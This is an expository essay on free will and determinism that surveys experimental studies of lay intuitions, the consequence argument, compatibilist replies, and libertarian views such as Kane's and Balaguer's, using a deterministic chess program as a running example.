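Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, doubted that people had accepted the story as written. They gave it to a new group, and 94 percent said Jill chose freely. In another version, the scientists altered her brain to make her vote for someone else, and everyone said she did not choose freely. But of those who had called her predicted vote free, 69 percent said she could still have voted for another candidate after the brain activity, and 84 percent said she could have changed her mind. Rose and colleagues attribute these answers to "intrusion," in which people's belief that choices are undetermined overrides the facts given in the story.

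A compatibilist might answer that Jill could have changed her mind in the sense that she would have if she had learned of a scandal about Green, and that this possibility does not make the actual prediction unreliable. Rose and colleagues partly answered this objection with a simpler story in which the scanner predicts which hand Jill will use to press a button. People tended to agree (5.2 out of 7 on average) that someone with exactly the same brain activity could still decide to use the other hand.

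The button story did not always produce intrusion. In an earlier experiment with the same story, 97 percent of participants said that Jill chose freely. Of these, only 24 percent thought she could have used the other hand once the predictive activity had occurred, but 62 percent said that she could have changed her mind when she became aware of her decision. The rate of intrusion therefore depends heavily on how researchers ask about it.

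In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics*, Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) tested 1,296 participants for the same error, using the supercomputer and repeating-universe stories. Some versions featured a robot instead of a person. Participants rated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the character would do something different. Half of those who read about a particular action gave a number above zero, as did 64 percent of those who read a general description. Participants who answered above zero were also more likely to attribute free will, especially to a person. The test is strict, since an answer of 1 counts as an error, but the findings make the early compatibilist results less convincing. Two-thirds of the participants also thought the story they read was impossible.

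### How often people misunderstand determinism

If some people read bypassing into these stories and others read chance into them, few may be judging determinism at all. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis tried to measure how common such mistakes are. They ran two studies, published in 2021, one using Universe A and the other the supercomputer. Each participant rated four statements designed to detect one type of mistake. The table shows how many participants made that mistake, judged by the average of their four answers.

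| Mistake | What people wrongly believe about a deterministic universe | Universe A | Supercomputer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | What people want and believe has no effect on what they do | 91% | 43% |
| Fatalism | John will eat French fries no matter what | 90% | 67% |
| Intrusion | There was a slight chance that John would choose differently | 57% | 71% |

By this measure, 70 percent of the 585 participants misunderstood determinism. The researchers emphasise the figure of 81 percent, which counts anyone who made even one mistake. As Murray and Nahmias had suspected, the description of Universe A led far more people to think that wants and beliefs have no effect.

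Both totals are probably too high, because some of the statements are disputed philosophical claims. Agreeing that it is not up to John whether he eats fries was treated as a sign of epiphenomenalism, but many incompatibilists would agree with this while accepting that John eats them because he wants to. Saying that it was open to John to choose something else counted as intrusion, but some compatibilists would say this too. However, nobody who understands determinism should think that John will eat fries no matter what, since he might not eat them if he disliked them.

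*Freedom and Chance* (Carstensen, 2021) compared the ideas of free will held by dualists, who believe that the mind is a separate substance from the body, and physicalists, who believe that everything is physical. Both groups considered free will incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance, once Carstensen corrected for a misunderstanding of determinism. Physicalists were more likely to mistakenly take determinism to mean that mental states have no effects, which at first made the two groups seem to have different ideas of free will.

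This is evidence against Nahmias's view that most people would be compatibilists if they did not confuse determinism with bypassing. It also suggests that belief in a soul is not what makes people incompatibilists. The physicalists' mistake is surprising, since they believe a person's thoughts are part of what the brain does.

### What people's judgments can settle

Nahmias and three colleagues argued in 2006 that surveys of the public are relevant to the study of free will, unlike the study of logical validity, because philosophers want a theory of free will that bears on ordinary beliefs about moral responsibility. A philosopher could easily show that nobody has free will by defining it as the ability to levitate, but people would have no reason to care about that result.

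Cova distinguishes several views of how much ordinary judgments matter. At the least, they might determine which side has to argue for its position. They might also be evidence about what free will requires, though a good argument could outweigh it. On the most ambitious view, they help fix what "free will" means, so a theory that ignored them would be about something other than free will.

All of these uses require people to have reasonably stable judgments about the right question. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that much of the disagreement found in experiments lies within individuals, who feel pulled both ways. If so, a survey in which 60 percent of people give compatibilist answers does not necessarily show that 60 percent are compatibilists. In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer are more pessimistic. They think people lack a working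 grasp of determinism and doubt that a different kind of survey would help.

The evidence about bypassing is more useful than these doubts suggest, because people do not need to understand determinism to judge someone whose reasons have no effect on what they do. They consistently treat such a person as unfree, and compatibilists and incompatibilists agree with them. But surveys can show only what people think freedom requires, not whether reasons affect what people do or whether determinism is true.

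A survey cannot settle whether free will is compatible with determinism either, even if everyone agrees on what free will is. The answer also depends on what determinism implies, and many of the participants were demonstrably wrong about that.

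## Whether a deterministic chess program could have moved otherwise

A simple chess program makes it easier to see what determinism implies about alternatives, because everyone agrees that the program is deterministic. It lists the legal moves in a position, works out the likely replies, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. Suppose that in one position it scores castling, in which the king and a rook move together, at 0.3 and capturing a knight at 0.5. It captures the knight. If its programmers restore the computer to exactly the same state and repeat the test, it will capture the knight every time.

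The programmers may still read the program's log and say that it considered castling and could have castled. They seem right, because castling was legal and the program contains working code for it. If so, a system determined to do one thing could sometimes have done another, and the same might hold for people. But what the programmers mean by "could have" may have little to do with free will.

### The consequence argument

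*The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism* (van Inwagen, 1975) gave the best-known argument that determinism leaves nobody any alternatives. Philosophers call it the consequence argument because it treats actions as consequences of the distant past and the laws of nature. In van Inwagen's example, a judge can spare a condemned criminal by raising his right hand at a certain time, T. The judge, whom nobody has tied, drugged or hypnotised, thinks calmly and keeps his hand down, and the criminal dies.

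In the argument, P0 completely describes the world at some time before the judge's birth, P completely describes the world at T, and L is all the laws of physics. A person who "could have rendered a proposition false" could have brought about something that would make it false. For example, someone who could have reached Chicago by midnight could have rendered false the proposition that they did not.

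1. If determinism is true, P0 and L together imply P.
2. If the judge had raised his hand at T, P would be false.
3. So if he could have raised his hand, he could have rendered P false.
4. If he could have rendered P false, and P0 and L together imply P, then he could have rendered the combination of P0 and L false.
5. If he could have rendered that combination false, he could have rendered L false.
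6. He could not have rendered L false.
7. So if determinism is true, he could not have raised his hand.

Step 5 relies on the premise that nobody can change the past. Van Inwagen considered the combined claim that the Spanish Armada lost in 1588 and that he himself never visits Alaska. He could make this false only by visiting Alaska, since he cannot change what happened to the Armada. For step 6, he imagined a physicist who could build a machine that accelerates protons past the speed of light. Even if the physicist never builds it, "nothing travels faster than light" is not a law, because nobody could falsify a law by experiment.

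Van Inwagen used "laws of physics" to mean laws of nature that are not about the voluntary behaviour of rational agents. He left open whether people could be free if laws about their voluntary behaviour determined their choices. His target is therefore the sort of determinism that would imply mechanism.

The argument is easy to adapt to the program:

1. The state of the computer when the programmers loaded the position, together with the rules by which its processor turns each state into the next, implies that the program will capture the knight.
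2. So if the program had castled, either the loaded state or the processor's rules would have been different.
3. Nothing the program does can affect what the programmers loaded.
4. Nothing the program does can affect the processor's rules.
5. So the program could not have castled.

Unlike laws of nature, the processor's rules can be violated. A stray particle might flip a bit in memory and make the program castle, but that would be a fault in the machine rather than an ability of the program.

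Defenders of ordinary speech think that an argument like this must contain a mistake, because people already have standards for what someone could have done, and those standards do not involve the distant past. Watson observes that he is able to take off his clothes, since they are not glued on and nobody will stop him. A member of a nudist club who stayed dressed at dinner could hardly excuse himself by saying that determinism made him unable to undress. Van Inwagen answered by imagining a doctrine that God foresees every act and that no foreseen act is free. The ordinary standards do not involve God's foresight either, yet the doctrine obviously conflicts with free will. Van Inwagen was right that the standards alone do not prove compatibilism. A compatibilist who holds that people in a deterministic world could have acted otherwise still has to explain what "could have" means and which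 step of the argument fails under that meaning.

### Would have, if it had chosen to

On the conditional analysis, "she could have done it" means that she would have done it if she had chosen to. Mill understood his own feeling of freedom roughly this way. In this sense, the judge could have raised his hand, because his arm worked and he would have raised it if he had chosen to. The program could have castled, because it would have done so if its search had selected that move. Both claims can be true in a deterministic world. Watson notes that anyone who accepts the analysis must reject the principle behind van Inwagen's fourth step, that a person who can falsify a proposition can falsify any proposition that implies it.

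This analysis runs into trouble when a person is unable to choose. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sweets while having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He cannot bring himself to choose to take one. But he would take one if he chose to, so the analysis implies that he could have taken one, which seems false.

A programming error can do the same thing to a chess program. Suppose a second version has working code for castling, but a bug always gives castling the lowest possible score. This version would castle if its search selected castling, so the conditional analysis implies that it could have castled too. The programmers would say that it couldn't have, and they would fix the bug. So when they say that the first version could have castled, they mean more than that it would have castled if its search had selected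 castling.

A defender of the analysis can add that the agent must also have been able to choose differently. But this uses "able" again, and if it means that the agent would have chosen differently if they had wanted to, we can ask whether they could have wanted to. Bruce Aune defended the analysis by arguing that Lehrer's criticism begs the question and that a similar one relies on ambiguities in "can". The example of the red sweets is hard to dismiss in this way, since compatibilists can also accept that a phobia can take away an ability.

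### David Lewis on breaking the laws

The philosopher David Lewis, who was no relation to C. S. Lewis, accepted that if he had raised his hand in a deterministic world, some law of nature would have been broken. He imagined an opponent who takes him to be claiming a marvellous power and asks, "Can you also bend spoons?" Uzquiano, in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?*, sets out the distinction with which Lewis answered:

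- Weak thesis: There is something I can do, and if I did it, some law would have been broken.
- Strong thesis: I can break a law.

Lewis accepted only the weak thesis. He thought that if the judge had raised his hand, the past would have been the same until shortly before T, when a tiny event contrary to the actual laws would have occurred, perhaps in a few of the judge's neurons. The decision and the movement would have followed. Raising his hand would not have been that event or caused it, because the event would already have happened.

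"Could have rendered false" is ambiguous in the same way. In the weak sense, step 6 of van Inwagen's argument is false, because the judge could have raised his hand, and if he had, a law would have been broken. In the strong sense, his own act has to falsify the proposition or cause something that does. Step 5 is then false, because raising his hand would have falsified the combination of P0 and L, but not L itself. Lewis concluded that no single sense makes every step true.

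Pruss (2010), in *Lewis on what we can do*, identifies the principle Lewis had to deny, which is that if I can do something, and something else would be true if I did it, then I can make that other thing true. There are good reasons to deny it. For example, a woman who carries an umbrella only when it rains can carry one today. If she did, it would be raining, but she cannot make it rain.

The umbrella example also suggests what is wrong with Lewis's reply. We think the woman can carry the umbrella because she could pick it up on a dry day too. The judge cannot raise his hand unless the law-breaking event happens first, and it never does. He might be more like a runner who would be wearing a medal if he had won the race, but who lost and so cannot wear it. Lewis could answer that the runner has no medal, whereas nothing is missing from the judge's arm, but the judge still lacks the earlier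 event he needs to decide differently, and he has no way to bring it about.

These grounds make it no easier to say that the program was able to castle. If it had castled, a bit would have flipped just before it compared the scores, and its programmers would have called this a malfunction. Lewis showed that the consequence argument is not a proof, because a compatibilist can consistently reject one of its steps, but this doesn't establish that anyone has the ability to do otherwise.

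### Taylor and Dennett's two programs

Taylor and Dennett (2010) argue in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* that incompatibilists ask the wrong question when they insist on exactly the same circumstances. They discuss a remark by the philosopher J. L. Austin, who missed a short putt and was sure he could have holed it with conditions "as they precisely were". Austin added that further experiments might confirm this. But another putt would take place in slightly different conditions, so it could confirm his claim only if the claim also covers similar putts.

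On Taylor and Dennett's account, something could have happened if it happens in at least one member of a set of possible worlds, and the speaker has to choose the set. If the set includes only worlds identical to this one before the putt, and determinism is true, Austin misses in all of them. A set that is too broad would include worlds where even a hopeless golfer holes the putt after years of lessons. They recommended using worlds very similar to the actual one.

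They illustrated the point with two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. The programs use pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed calculation, so each game differs from the last. Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their observation that if someone switched the computer off and restarted the same program, exactly the same series of games would follow. The whole tournament is deterministic, but watching it is still a good way to learn what each program can do, and much better than watching a single game repeated forever.

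A hypothetical test shows how this works for castling. Three programs each capture the knight in the original position. The programmers then run each program 1,000 times with small changes to its clock, its pseudo-random numbers and the position of an unimportant pawn.

| Program | Move in the original run | Times it castles in 1,000 varied runs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal version | Captures the knight | 310 |
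| Version with the scoring bug | Captures the knight | 0 |
| Program that picks any legal move at random | Captures the knight | 28 |

The test distinguishes the normal version from the one with the bug, which the conditional analysis could not do. The difference is a fact about how the programs work, and it holds even though they are deterministic. It probably also captures much of what the programmers meant.

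Steward (2006), in *Determinism and Inevitability*, objects that people who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in the actual situation, not in a slightly different one. This seems right. A man who regrets shouting at his son would find little comfort in hearing that he would have stayed calm if he had slept ten minutes longer. Taylor and Dennett can reply that looking at slightly different situations shows whether the man is generally able to control his temper. But an incompatibilist can agree that he has this general ability and still doubt that he could have used it on that occasion.

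Steward also argues that counting nearby worlds does not capture ability. The random program castles in some of the varied runs, but only in the way that a bad golfer sometimes holes a putt. Castling in more of the runs would not be enough either, because that would show that success was likely, which is different from being able to succeed. Steward thinks that when Austin says he could have holed the putt, he is describing a skill he actually had, and that he can be right about this without considering other worlds.

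In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett also used the Game of Life to argue that determinism does not imply inevitability. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Some patterns, called gliders, move across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders and then repair themselves. Dennett argued that a deterministic world can therefore contain things that avoid harm, and that whatever they avoid was not inevitable. Steward answers that no incompatibilist thinks events that never happened were inevitable. Incompatibilists make their claim about events that did happen, such as the eater's survival, which was bound to happen given the grid's starting state.

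A source of true randomness, such as a Geiger counter, would let the program castle from exactly the same state. Information Philosopher objects that Taylor and Dennett underrate the difference between true randomness and pseudo-random numbers, which a fast enough computer could work out. The difference matters in cryptography, but true randomness doesn't seem to give the program more control over its move. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010) similarly argues that if a person could have acted differently with everything in their mind exactly the same, then nothing in their mind explains why they did one thing rather than another.

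### McCarthy's robots

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought that useful robots would need a simple kind of free will and that designers could give it to them. In his account, a deterministic robot first computes which actions are possible and what each would lead to, then performs the one whose result it prefers. It can represent "I can, but I won't" about an action and behave accordingly. McCarthy thought that chess programs have this kind of free will and that almost no animal behaviour shows it, because few animals compare the consequences of different actions.

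The computer scientist David McAllester gave a similar answer in Computational Complexity's *Does a Chess Program have Free Will?* (2005). He argued that a program that is still calculating has options in the same sense as a person who hasn't decided yet. It "could" advance a pawn if the rules permit the move. One reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will, since it too might go in various directions. The objection doesn't work against McCarthy, because a rock doesn't work out where each path leads and then choose one.

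McCarthy's account explains why even a deterministic agent needs the idea of what it can do. A program that listed only the move it was going to make would have nothing to compare it with, and it cannot identify that move until it has compared the alternatives. This fits what Ismael and Kapitan found about people who deliberate.

An agent can be wrong about its options. Van Inwagen's man in a room with two doors may consider leaving by either, although one is locked. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes proposed a test for what a machine can really do. It treats the machine as one part of a larger system and disregards the machine's own program. The machine can bring about a result if some series of signals, sent out in its place, would do so. For example, a robot can open a door if some series of signals to its motors would open it. This test rules out the locked door without requiring the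 robot to be undetermined.

McCarthy's test removes too much because it disregards the part that chooses the action. The right signals would have made Lehrer's hand pick up a red sweet and would make the faulty chess program castle, but neither Lehrer nor the program could have selected that action on its own. The test establishes what a body or a machine could carry out, and incompatibilists never doubted that the judge's arm could go up.

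### List on levels of description

List agrees with incompatibilists that free will requires real alternatives, whereas some compatibilists think an agent can be free without any. But he thinks what is possible depends on the level at which one describes the world. A physicist might describe a person by the state of every particle (a microstate), while a friend might describe the same person by what they believe, want and are considering (an agent-level state). Many different microstates can realise the same agent-level state, just as many arrangements of molecules can give a room the same temperature.

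For example, the woman at the party is in agent-level state A when she is tired, enjoying a conversation and undecided about leaving. Only two microstates, a1 and a2, realise A, and the laws of physics are deterministic.

| Microstate now | Agent-level state now | Next microstate | Agent-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A: undecided | b1 | B: she leaves |
| a2 | A: undecided | c1 | C: she stays |

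A result is possible relative to a state if the laws allow at least one course of events that leads from that state to that result. So:

- the results possible relative to a1 are {B};
- the results possible relative to a2 are {C};
- the results possible relative to A are {B, C}.

Each microstate has only one possible future, but A has two. Nothing in the example breaks a law or happens by chance at the physical level. The example shows that a system can be deterministic under one description and indeterministic under another. List can therefore accept van Inwagen's conclusion as a claim about what is physically possible, but he denies that physical possibility is what matters when people ask what an agent could have done.

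### Whether the openness is only ignorance

It may seem that B and C are both "open" only to someone who does not know the microstate. Describing a pack of cards as "shuffled" leaves open whether the top card is red or black, but the card already has a colour, which anyone can see by turning it over. Similarly, the woman is already in a1 or a2, and a scientist who knew which could predict whether she will leave.

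This objection confuses what a state allows with what somebody knows. State A allows both results even if a scientist knows that the woman is in microstate a1. The scientist can then predict what she will do, but another woman in state A might still stay. Being tired and enjoying the conversation are also real features of the woman that help to explain what she does, so state A is not just a gap in someone's information.

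The same can be said of the cards, which is a problem for List. The description "a shuffled pack" allows a red card or a black one, whatever anybody knows, but nobody thinks that the pack has alternatives in any sense that matters to freedom. List distinguishes the woman from the pack by how we explain her behaviour. Political scientists explain a vote by assuming that the voter could choose between several parties, compared them and picked one. He argues that such explanations would make no sense if people had no options. In his posts on the Brains Blog, he calls free will a higher-level phenomenon that emerges from physical processes, as organisms and economies do.

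This is a good reason to treat the woman as choosing, but a weaker reason to think she could have chosen differently. An explanation may list several options even if every microstate that realises the agent's beliefs and desires leads to the same one. For example, every brain state that realises the tastes and principles of the vegetarian at the restaurant might lead her to order the curry. The curry would then be the only possible result given her agent-level state, although List would still want to say that she could have ordered the steak.

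The example also leaves open how much control the woman has. State A already includes all her reasons, so they cannot explain why B happens rather than C. That depends on whether she is in a1 or a2, which may differ in the timing of a few neurons, and she does not choose between them. List has an answer to the claim that deterministic physics leaves only one future at every level, but he has not shown that it is up to her whether B or C happens.

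### Why List denies free will to the chess program

List denies that the chess program has free will, although it seems to fit his account well. It has something like a goal, considers every legal move and chooses the one with the best score. But he argues that a simpler description explains its behaviour equally well. This description treats the program as a deterministic system whose states are board positions, with a rule that assigns one next position to each. The rule contains no reference to options or choices. List makes the same point about a thermostat, which someone could describe as believing that a room is too cold and choosing to turn on the heating. He thinks we should credit a system with free will only if treating it as choosing clearly explains more than describing it without choices.

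List admits in a footnote that the simpler description may still involve choice. If the only way to state the rule is "move to whichever position the program scores highest", the description still includes a goal and a comparison of options. Writing out the next move for every position would avoid this, but there are more than 10^40 legal positions, so nobody could do it. The alternative is to follow the program's calculations step by step, which is possible in principle but, as Dennett observed, of little use to an opponent.

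A program that breaks ties with pseudo-random numbers raises another difficulty, because it may play different moves from the same position. When we describe the program by its positions and goals, it has more than one possible future, just as the woman in state A does. List can still say that it is too simple to count as an agent, but not that a rule assigning one move to each position describes it fully.

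List's standard also makes free will depend on how complicated a system is. He accepts that an AI system so complex that nobody could practically explain it without mentioning choices would have the same claim to free will as a human. But improved neuroscience could make it much easier to explain a person without mentioning choices, and the person would not have lost any abilities. List tries to avoid this problem by treating a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in. He would then need to say what gives humans alternatives that the chess program lacks, apart from their being hard to explain without mentioning choices.

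## Kane's businesswoman and the libertarian need for indeterminism

List looked for real alternatives at the level of beliefs and desires and let the underlying physics be deterministic. Libertarians want at least some choices to be undetermined outright. But if nothing settles beforehand what a person will choose, the choice looks like an accident that happens to them. In *Libertarianism*, Robert Kane (2009) responds with the example of a businesswoman who is on her way to an important meeting when she sees an assault in an alley. She wants to stop and get help, but also to go on and make a sale. Kane argues that her choice can be undetermined and still be hers, whichever way it goes.

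### Choices that form a character

Kane grants that people in a deterministic world could act voluntarily, for reasons and without coercion. But he thinks free will also requires ultimate responsibility, which means that a person must be at least partly responsible for anything that was sufficient to produce the act. If the businesswoman's kindness guarantees that she will stop, she must have helped to make herself kind through earlier choices. If those choices had sufficient causes too, she must be partly responsible for those causes, and so on back to causes before her birth, for which she can't be responsible. She can therefore have ultimate responsibility only if some of her past choices had no sufficient cause. Kane calls such choices self-forming actions.

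Most free choices could then be determined. Someone who has become honest through hard choices may be unable to lie to a friend, but Kane thinks she still tells the truth of her own free will. He therefore relies less than the consequence argument does on whether a person could have acted otherwise at a given moment, and more on where the person's character came from.

### Two efforts in one brain

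Kane describes the businesswoman's struggle as a contest between two networks of neurons:

1. One network processes her reasons for stopping, and the other her reasons for going on.
2. The networks are connected, so the activity of each is noise that hinders the other.
3. The conflict stirs up chaos in her brain, which makes it sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons.
4. One network reaches a threshold of activity despite the noise, and this amounts to her choice.

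Kane compares the businesswoman to someone who solves a mathematical problem despite distracting noise. Even if their success was undetermined, they still solved it. He also imagines a husband who, during an argument, swings his arm down on his wife's favourite glass table top. Undetermined events in his nerves might weaken the blow, but if the glass breaks, he can't credibly blame chance.

The husband has only one aim, so he fails if the table doesn't break. The businesswoman is trying both to stop and to go on to her meeting. If she fails to go on, it is because she has succeeded in stopping, and she stopped for reasons she accepts.

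Critics doubt that anyone tries to make two incompatible choices at once. A torn person usually seems to be trying to decide, not trying to decide each way. Kane answers that the brain can process different kinds of information in parallel. It can, but people see a car's colour and movement at the same time without making two efforts. And if the businesswoman does make both efforts and then stops to help, it is unclear whether she deserves some blame for having tried to walk away.

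### Whether brains work this way

Kane's account requires undetermined events in the brain large enough to change a choice, and this noise must come from the competing motive. The evidence is best for neural noise in general. Balaguer (2009), in *Why there are no good arguments for any interesting version of determinism*, cites a neuroscience textbook on the junctions between neurons. A signal that reaches a junction does not always release the chemical that carries it across, and sometimes the chemical is released without a signal. The same stimulus also produces different patterns of firing from one trial to the next.

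Neuroscientists describe these processes with probabilities, but insurers do the same for car crashes, which may still have sufficient causes. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Balaguer that nobody knew how much of the randomness came from quantum events and how much from the ordinary jostling of molecules. Chaos would amplify any undetermined events, but it doesn't show that there are any, because a chaotic system can be fully deterministic.

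In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a neuron could remain for at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a superposition, a quantum state in which it is not definitely in one condition or another. Neural processes take at least 10⁻³ seconds, which is ten billion times longer. Balaguer replies that undetermined events in single molecules might still affect whether a neuron fires, even if the whole neuron is never in a superposition. His reply leaves that possibility open but is not evidence that such events do affect firing.

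The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky argues in *Determined* (2023) that quantum randomness probably disappears long before it could affect behaviour. Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, points out that a laboratory instrument can turn a quantum event into a visible reading. But physicists build such instruments to amplify quantum events, and a brain would need some comparable way to do so.

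Kane cites no experiment showing that inner conflict makes the brain more sensitive to chance. Schurger's model resembles Kane's account in that random fluctuations carry brain activity over a threshold before a movement. But these fluctuations explain the timing of a wrist flick made for no particular reason, and the model would work equally well if they had hidden causes.

### Replaying the choice a thousand times

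Even if brains work as Kane supposes, the choice may still be a matter of luck. Van Inwagen, who defended the consequence argument, pressed this objection in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000). He imagined a woman, Alice, who has to choose between lying and telling the truth. God then returns the universe to exactly its state before the choice and lets events run again, a thousand times. Peped's *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* quotes his figures, in which Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. Van Inwagen thought that anyone watching would become convinced that the next result was "a matter of chance".

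Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, sets out the premises of this argument, which philosophers call the rollback argument. For the businesswoman, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If her choice is undetermined, she stops in some replays and goes on in others.
2. As the replays mount up, the share in which she stops settles near some figure, such as 49 percent.
3. So just before her original choice, she had about a 49 percent chance of stopping.
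4. A choice with a fixed chance of this kind is like the toss of a slightly biased coin.
5. So her choice was not free.

Buchak objects to the second step. Shares settle in this way only if the businesswoman has the same probability of stopping in each replay, which is what the argument is meant to prove. She might stop once, go on in the next 9 replays, stop in the next 90 and go on in the next 900. She would then have stopped in 10 percent of the first 10 replays, 91 percent of the first 100 and about 9 percent of the first 1,000. If the pattern continued, the share would never settle.

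Buchak is right about the logic, but the objection does little to help Kane, who has no reason to deny that undetermined events in neurons have ordinary probabilities. It is also hard to see why the woman would have more control over a choice with no definite probability than over a choice with one.

Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes. If an implant in the businesswoman's brain selected one of her two inclinations at random, nobody would call the result an exercise of free will. Kane could reply that the noise in his example comes from her own desires rather than a device, but she does not control that noise either.

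### Kane's answer to the luck objection

Kane accepts that the outcome may depend on whether certain neurons fire, and that the businesswoman cannot make them fire. He denies that this takes away her responsibility. People control their arms without controlling individual neurons, and the husband is responsible for breaking the table even though his success depended on chance.

Kane also admits that chance reduces control. He imagines three assassins, each of whom kills a prime minister. The first had a 50 percent chance of success and the second an 80 percent chance, because of undetermined wavering in their arms. The third was certain to succeed. It would be absurd to sentence them to 50, 80 and 100 years. They are equally guilty, so in Kane's view less control does not mean less responsibility.

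But the assassins had all settled on murder before chance played any part, and chance affected only whether they succeeded. In the businesswoman's case, chance affects which of two aims she acts on. Two women could be exactly alike until one stops and the other walks on. Kane is right to insist that each acts on purpose and for a reason of her own, so neither choice is like a twitch. But nothing about the women explains why only one of them stopped, and that difference is what we would praise one and blame the other for.

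The Information Philosopher's *Robert Kane's Libertarianism* quotes the philosopher Randolph Clarke, who objects that such a view gives people no more active control than compatibilism does. Kane can answer that it does give them a character whose origins do not all lie outside them. The value of having such a character depends on whether an origin that involves luck is better than a determined one.

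### Balaguer on torn decisions

Balaguer goes further than Kane and thinks the right kind of indeterminism increases a person's control. His example in *Libertarianism* (2023) is Ralph, who orders chocolate pie while feeling completely torn between chocolate and apple. Balaguer calls this a torn decision because Ralph has reasons for both options, has no belief about which is better, and chooses without resolving the conflict. People also make torn decisions about serious matters, such as whether to accept a good job in a city they dislike.

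Suppose Ralph chose between two pies, that the complete state of the world and the laws of nature gave each a probability of about 0.5, and that nothing else significantly influenced his choice. Balaguer argues that Ralph then controlled the choice, because he made it consciously and for his own reasons, and nothing made him choose as he did. If an advertisement he had forgotten had swayed him towards chocolate, it would have partly determined his choice. Indeterminism protects his control by ruling out such influences.

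Balaguer believes that decisions are events in the brain. He argues that the quantum events would be parts of Ralph's decision and not earlier causes of it, so they would not have made the decision instead of Ralph. In the same way, a baseball breaks a window even though the particles in the baseball break it too.

Replays don't trouble Balaguer either. If Ralph is torn, we should expect him to choose chocolate in about half of the replays. But we would expect the same result if something in his head worked like a coin toss, so the pattern doesn't support one description over the other.

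Treating every influence outside Ralph's conscious reasons as a threat is problematic. Ralph may have always liked chocolate slightly more without noticing, and a choice that reflects this preference seems more his own than one that ignores it. Indeterminism would stop the advertisement from determining his choice, but it would also stop this part of his character from determining it.

The philosopher Derk Pereboom objects that nothing in Balaguer's account, including Ralph, causes the choice to be chocolate rather than apple. Balaguer answers that there are several kinds of control, and that the kind he describes is worth wanting even if it isn't the kind Pereboom means. The defence is reasonable, but it makes the claim that indeterminism increases control much less ambitious than it first sounds.

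Balaguer considers it an open empirical question whether some torn decisions are undetermined in the way this freedom requires, and thinks there is no good reason to believe either answer. He argues that the feeling of freedom cannot settle the question, because intuition is no better at detecting indeterminism in subatomic physics than at counting the planets around Alpha Centauri.

Balaguer also doesn't think that the brain scans that predicted button presses seconds in advance have settled whether decisions are determined. He suggests that in perhaps a fifth of cases, people had unconsciously planned which button to press. Detecting those plans and guessing the rest would give 60 percent accuracy (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), the highest the scans reached, and most of the decisions could still have been undetermined.

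The hypothesis would be false if hidden influences significantly affected every torn decision. Experiments can find such influences in particular cases, but Balaguer needs only some torn decisions to be without them. Since nobody can restore a brain and its surroundings to exactly the same state, no experiment can directly check that the probabilities were even. The question is empirical, as he says, but may remain open for a very long time.

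### Where else chance might come in

Kane and Balaguer put chance at the moment of choice and accept that the brain is an ordinary physical system. Other libertarian proposals differ on one or both points.

| View | What indeterminism does | Can physical processes, chance included, fully explain a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Kane | Leaves open which effort succeeds | Yes |
| Balaguer | Leaves open which of several equally attractive options a torn person picks | Yes |
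| Two-stage models | Affects which options and considerations come to mind | Yes |
| Agent causation | Leaves room for the agent to cause the choice | No |
| Steward | Leaves room for an animal to settle what its body does | No |
| Mitchell | Leaves room for the organism's reasons to shape what happens | No |

### Chance in what comes to mind

In two-stage models, chance helps produce the options, and the person's character and reasons then largely determine which one they choose. The Information Philosopher's *Two-Stage Models of Free Will* traces the idea to William James in 1884. Dennett, though a compatibilist, offered libertarians a version in 1978.

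Suppose chance determines whether the businesswoman remembers, as she reaches the alley, that a stranger once helped her brother. If she remembers, her values lead her to stop; otherwise, she walks on. Her behaviour still varies between replays, but this account has an advantage over Kane's model because she never judges that she ought to stop and then walks on by chance.

The drawback is that luck enters earlier. She does not control which memories occur to her, and once they do, only one choice is possible. Doyle adds in *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will* that people can reject their options and send them back for "second thoughts". This gives them another chance to notice something important, but what they notice may again be a matter of luck.

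The model would be wrong about the brain if earlier states fully determined which options came to mind, or if chance mainly affected how they were compared. Even if the model is right, a libertarian still has to explain why the chance must be genuine, because a computer could use pseudo-random numbers to generate options just as usefully.

### Agents as causes

Roderick Chisholm thought that an action could be neither determined by earlier events nor random, but instead caused by the agent, as Ekstrom (2016) explains in *Toward a plausible event-causal indeterminist account of free will*. On this view, the businesswoman herself causes her choice, and her causing it does not consist in events such as neurons firing or a desire arising. Timothy O'Connor holds that this power depends on the person's physical structure but is "ontologically primitive", meaning that it is not made up of anything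 more basic.

Supporters of agent causation reject mechanism because, on their view, a complete list of physical causes would leave out the woman. Van Inwagen designed the rollback argument with this view in mind. If she causes herself to stop in 493 replays and to go on in 508, calling her the cause does not explain why she did one rather than the other this time. Buchak suggests that supporters could deny that such choices have probabilities, but admits that this is difficult if a choice is also the kind of event physicists study.

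Pereboom raises a related problem for agent causation. Suppose physicists could calculate the probability of each movement from the state of the brain. If agents have their own influence, we might expect people's movements to depart from those probabilities over many choices. If the movements always matched, the agents' free choices would be fitting the physical probabilities by an extraordinary coincidence. A good match would therefore count heavily against agent causation, though scientists are nowhere near being able to test for one.

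*The libertarian predicament* criticises the leading versions of libertarianism from a more sympathetic position. It argues that they cannot explain why indeterminism is necessary, because they treat agent causation as an extra factor that turns an ordinary intentional action into a free one. It recommends asking instead whether action itself could exist in a deterministic world.

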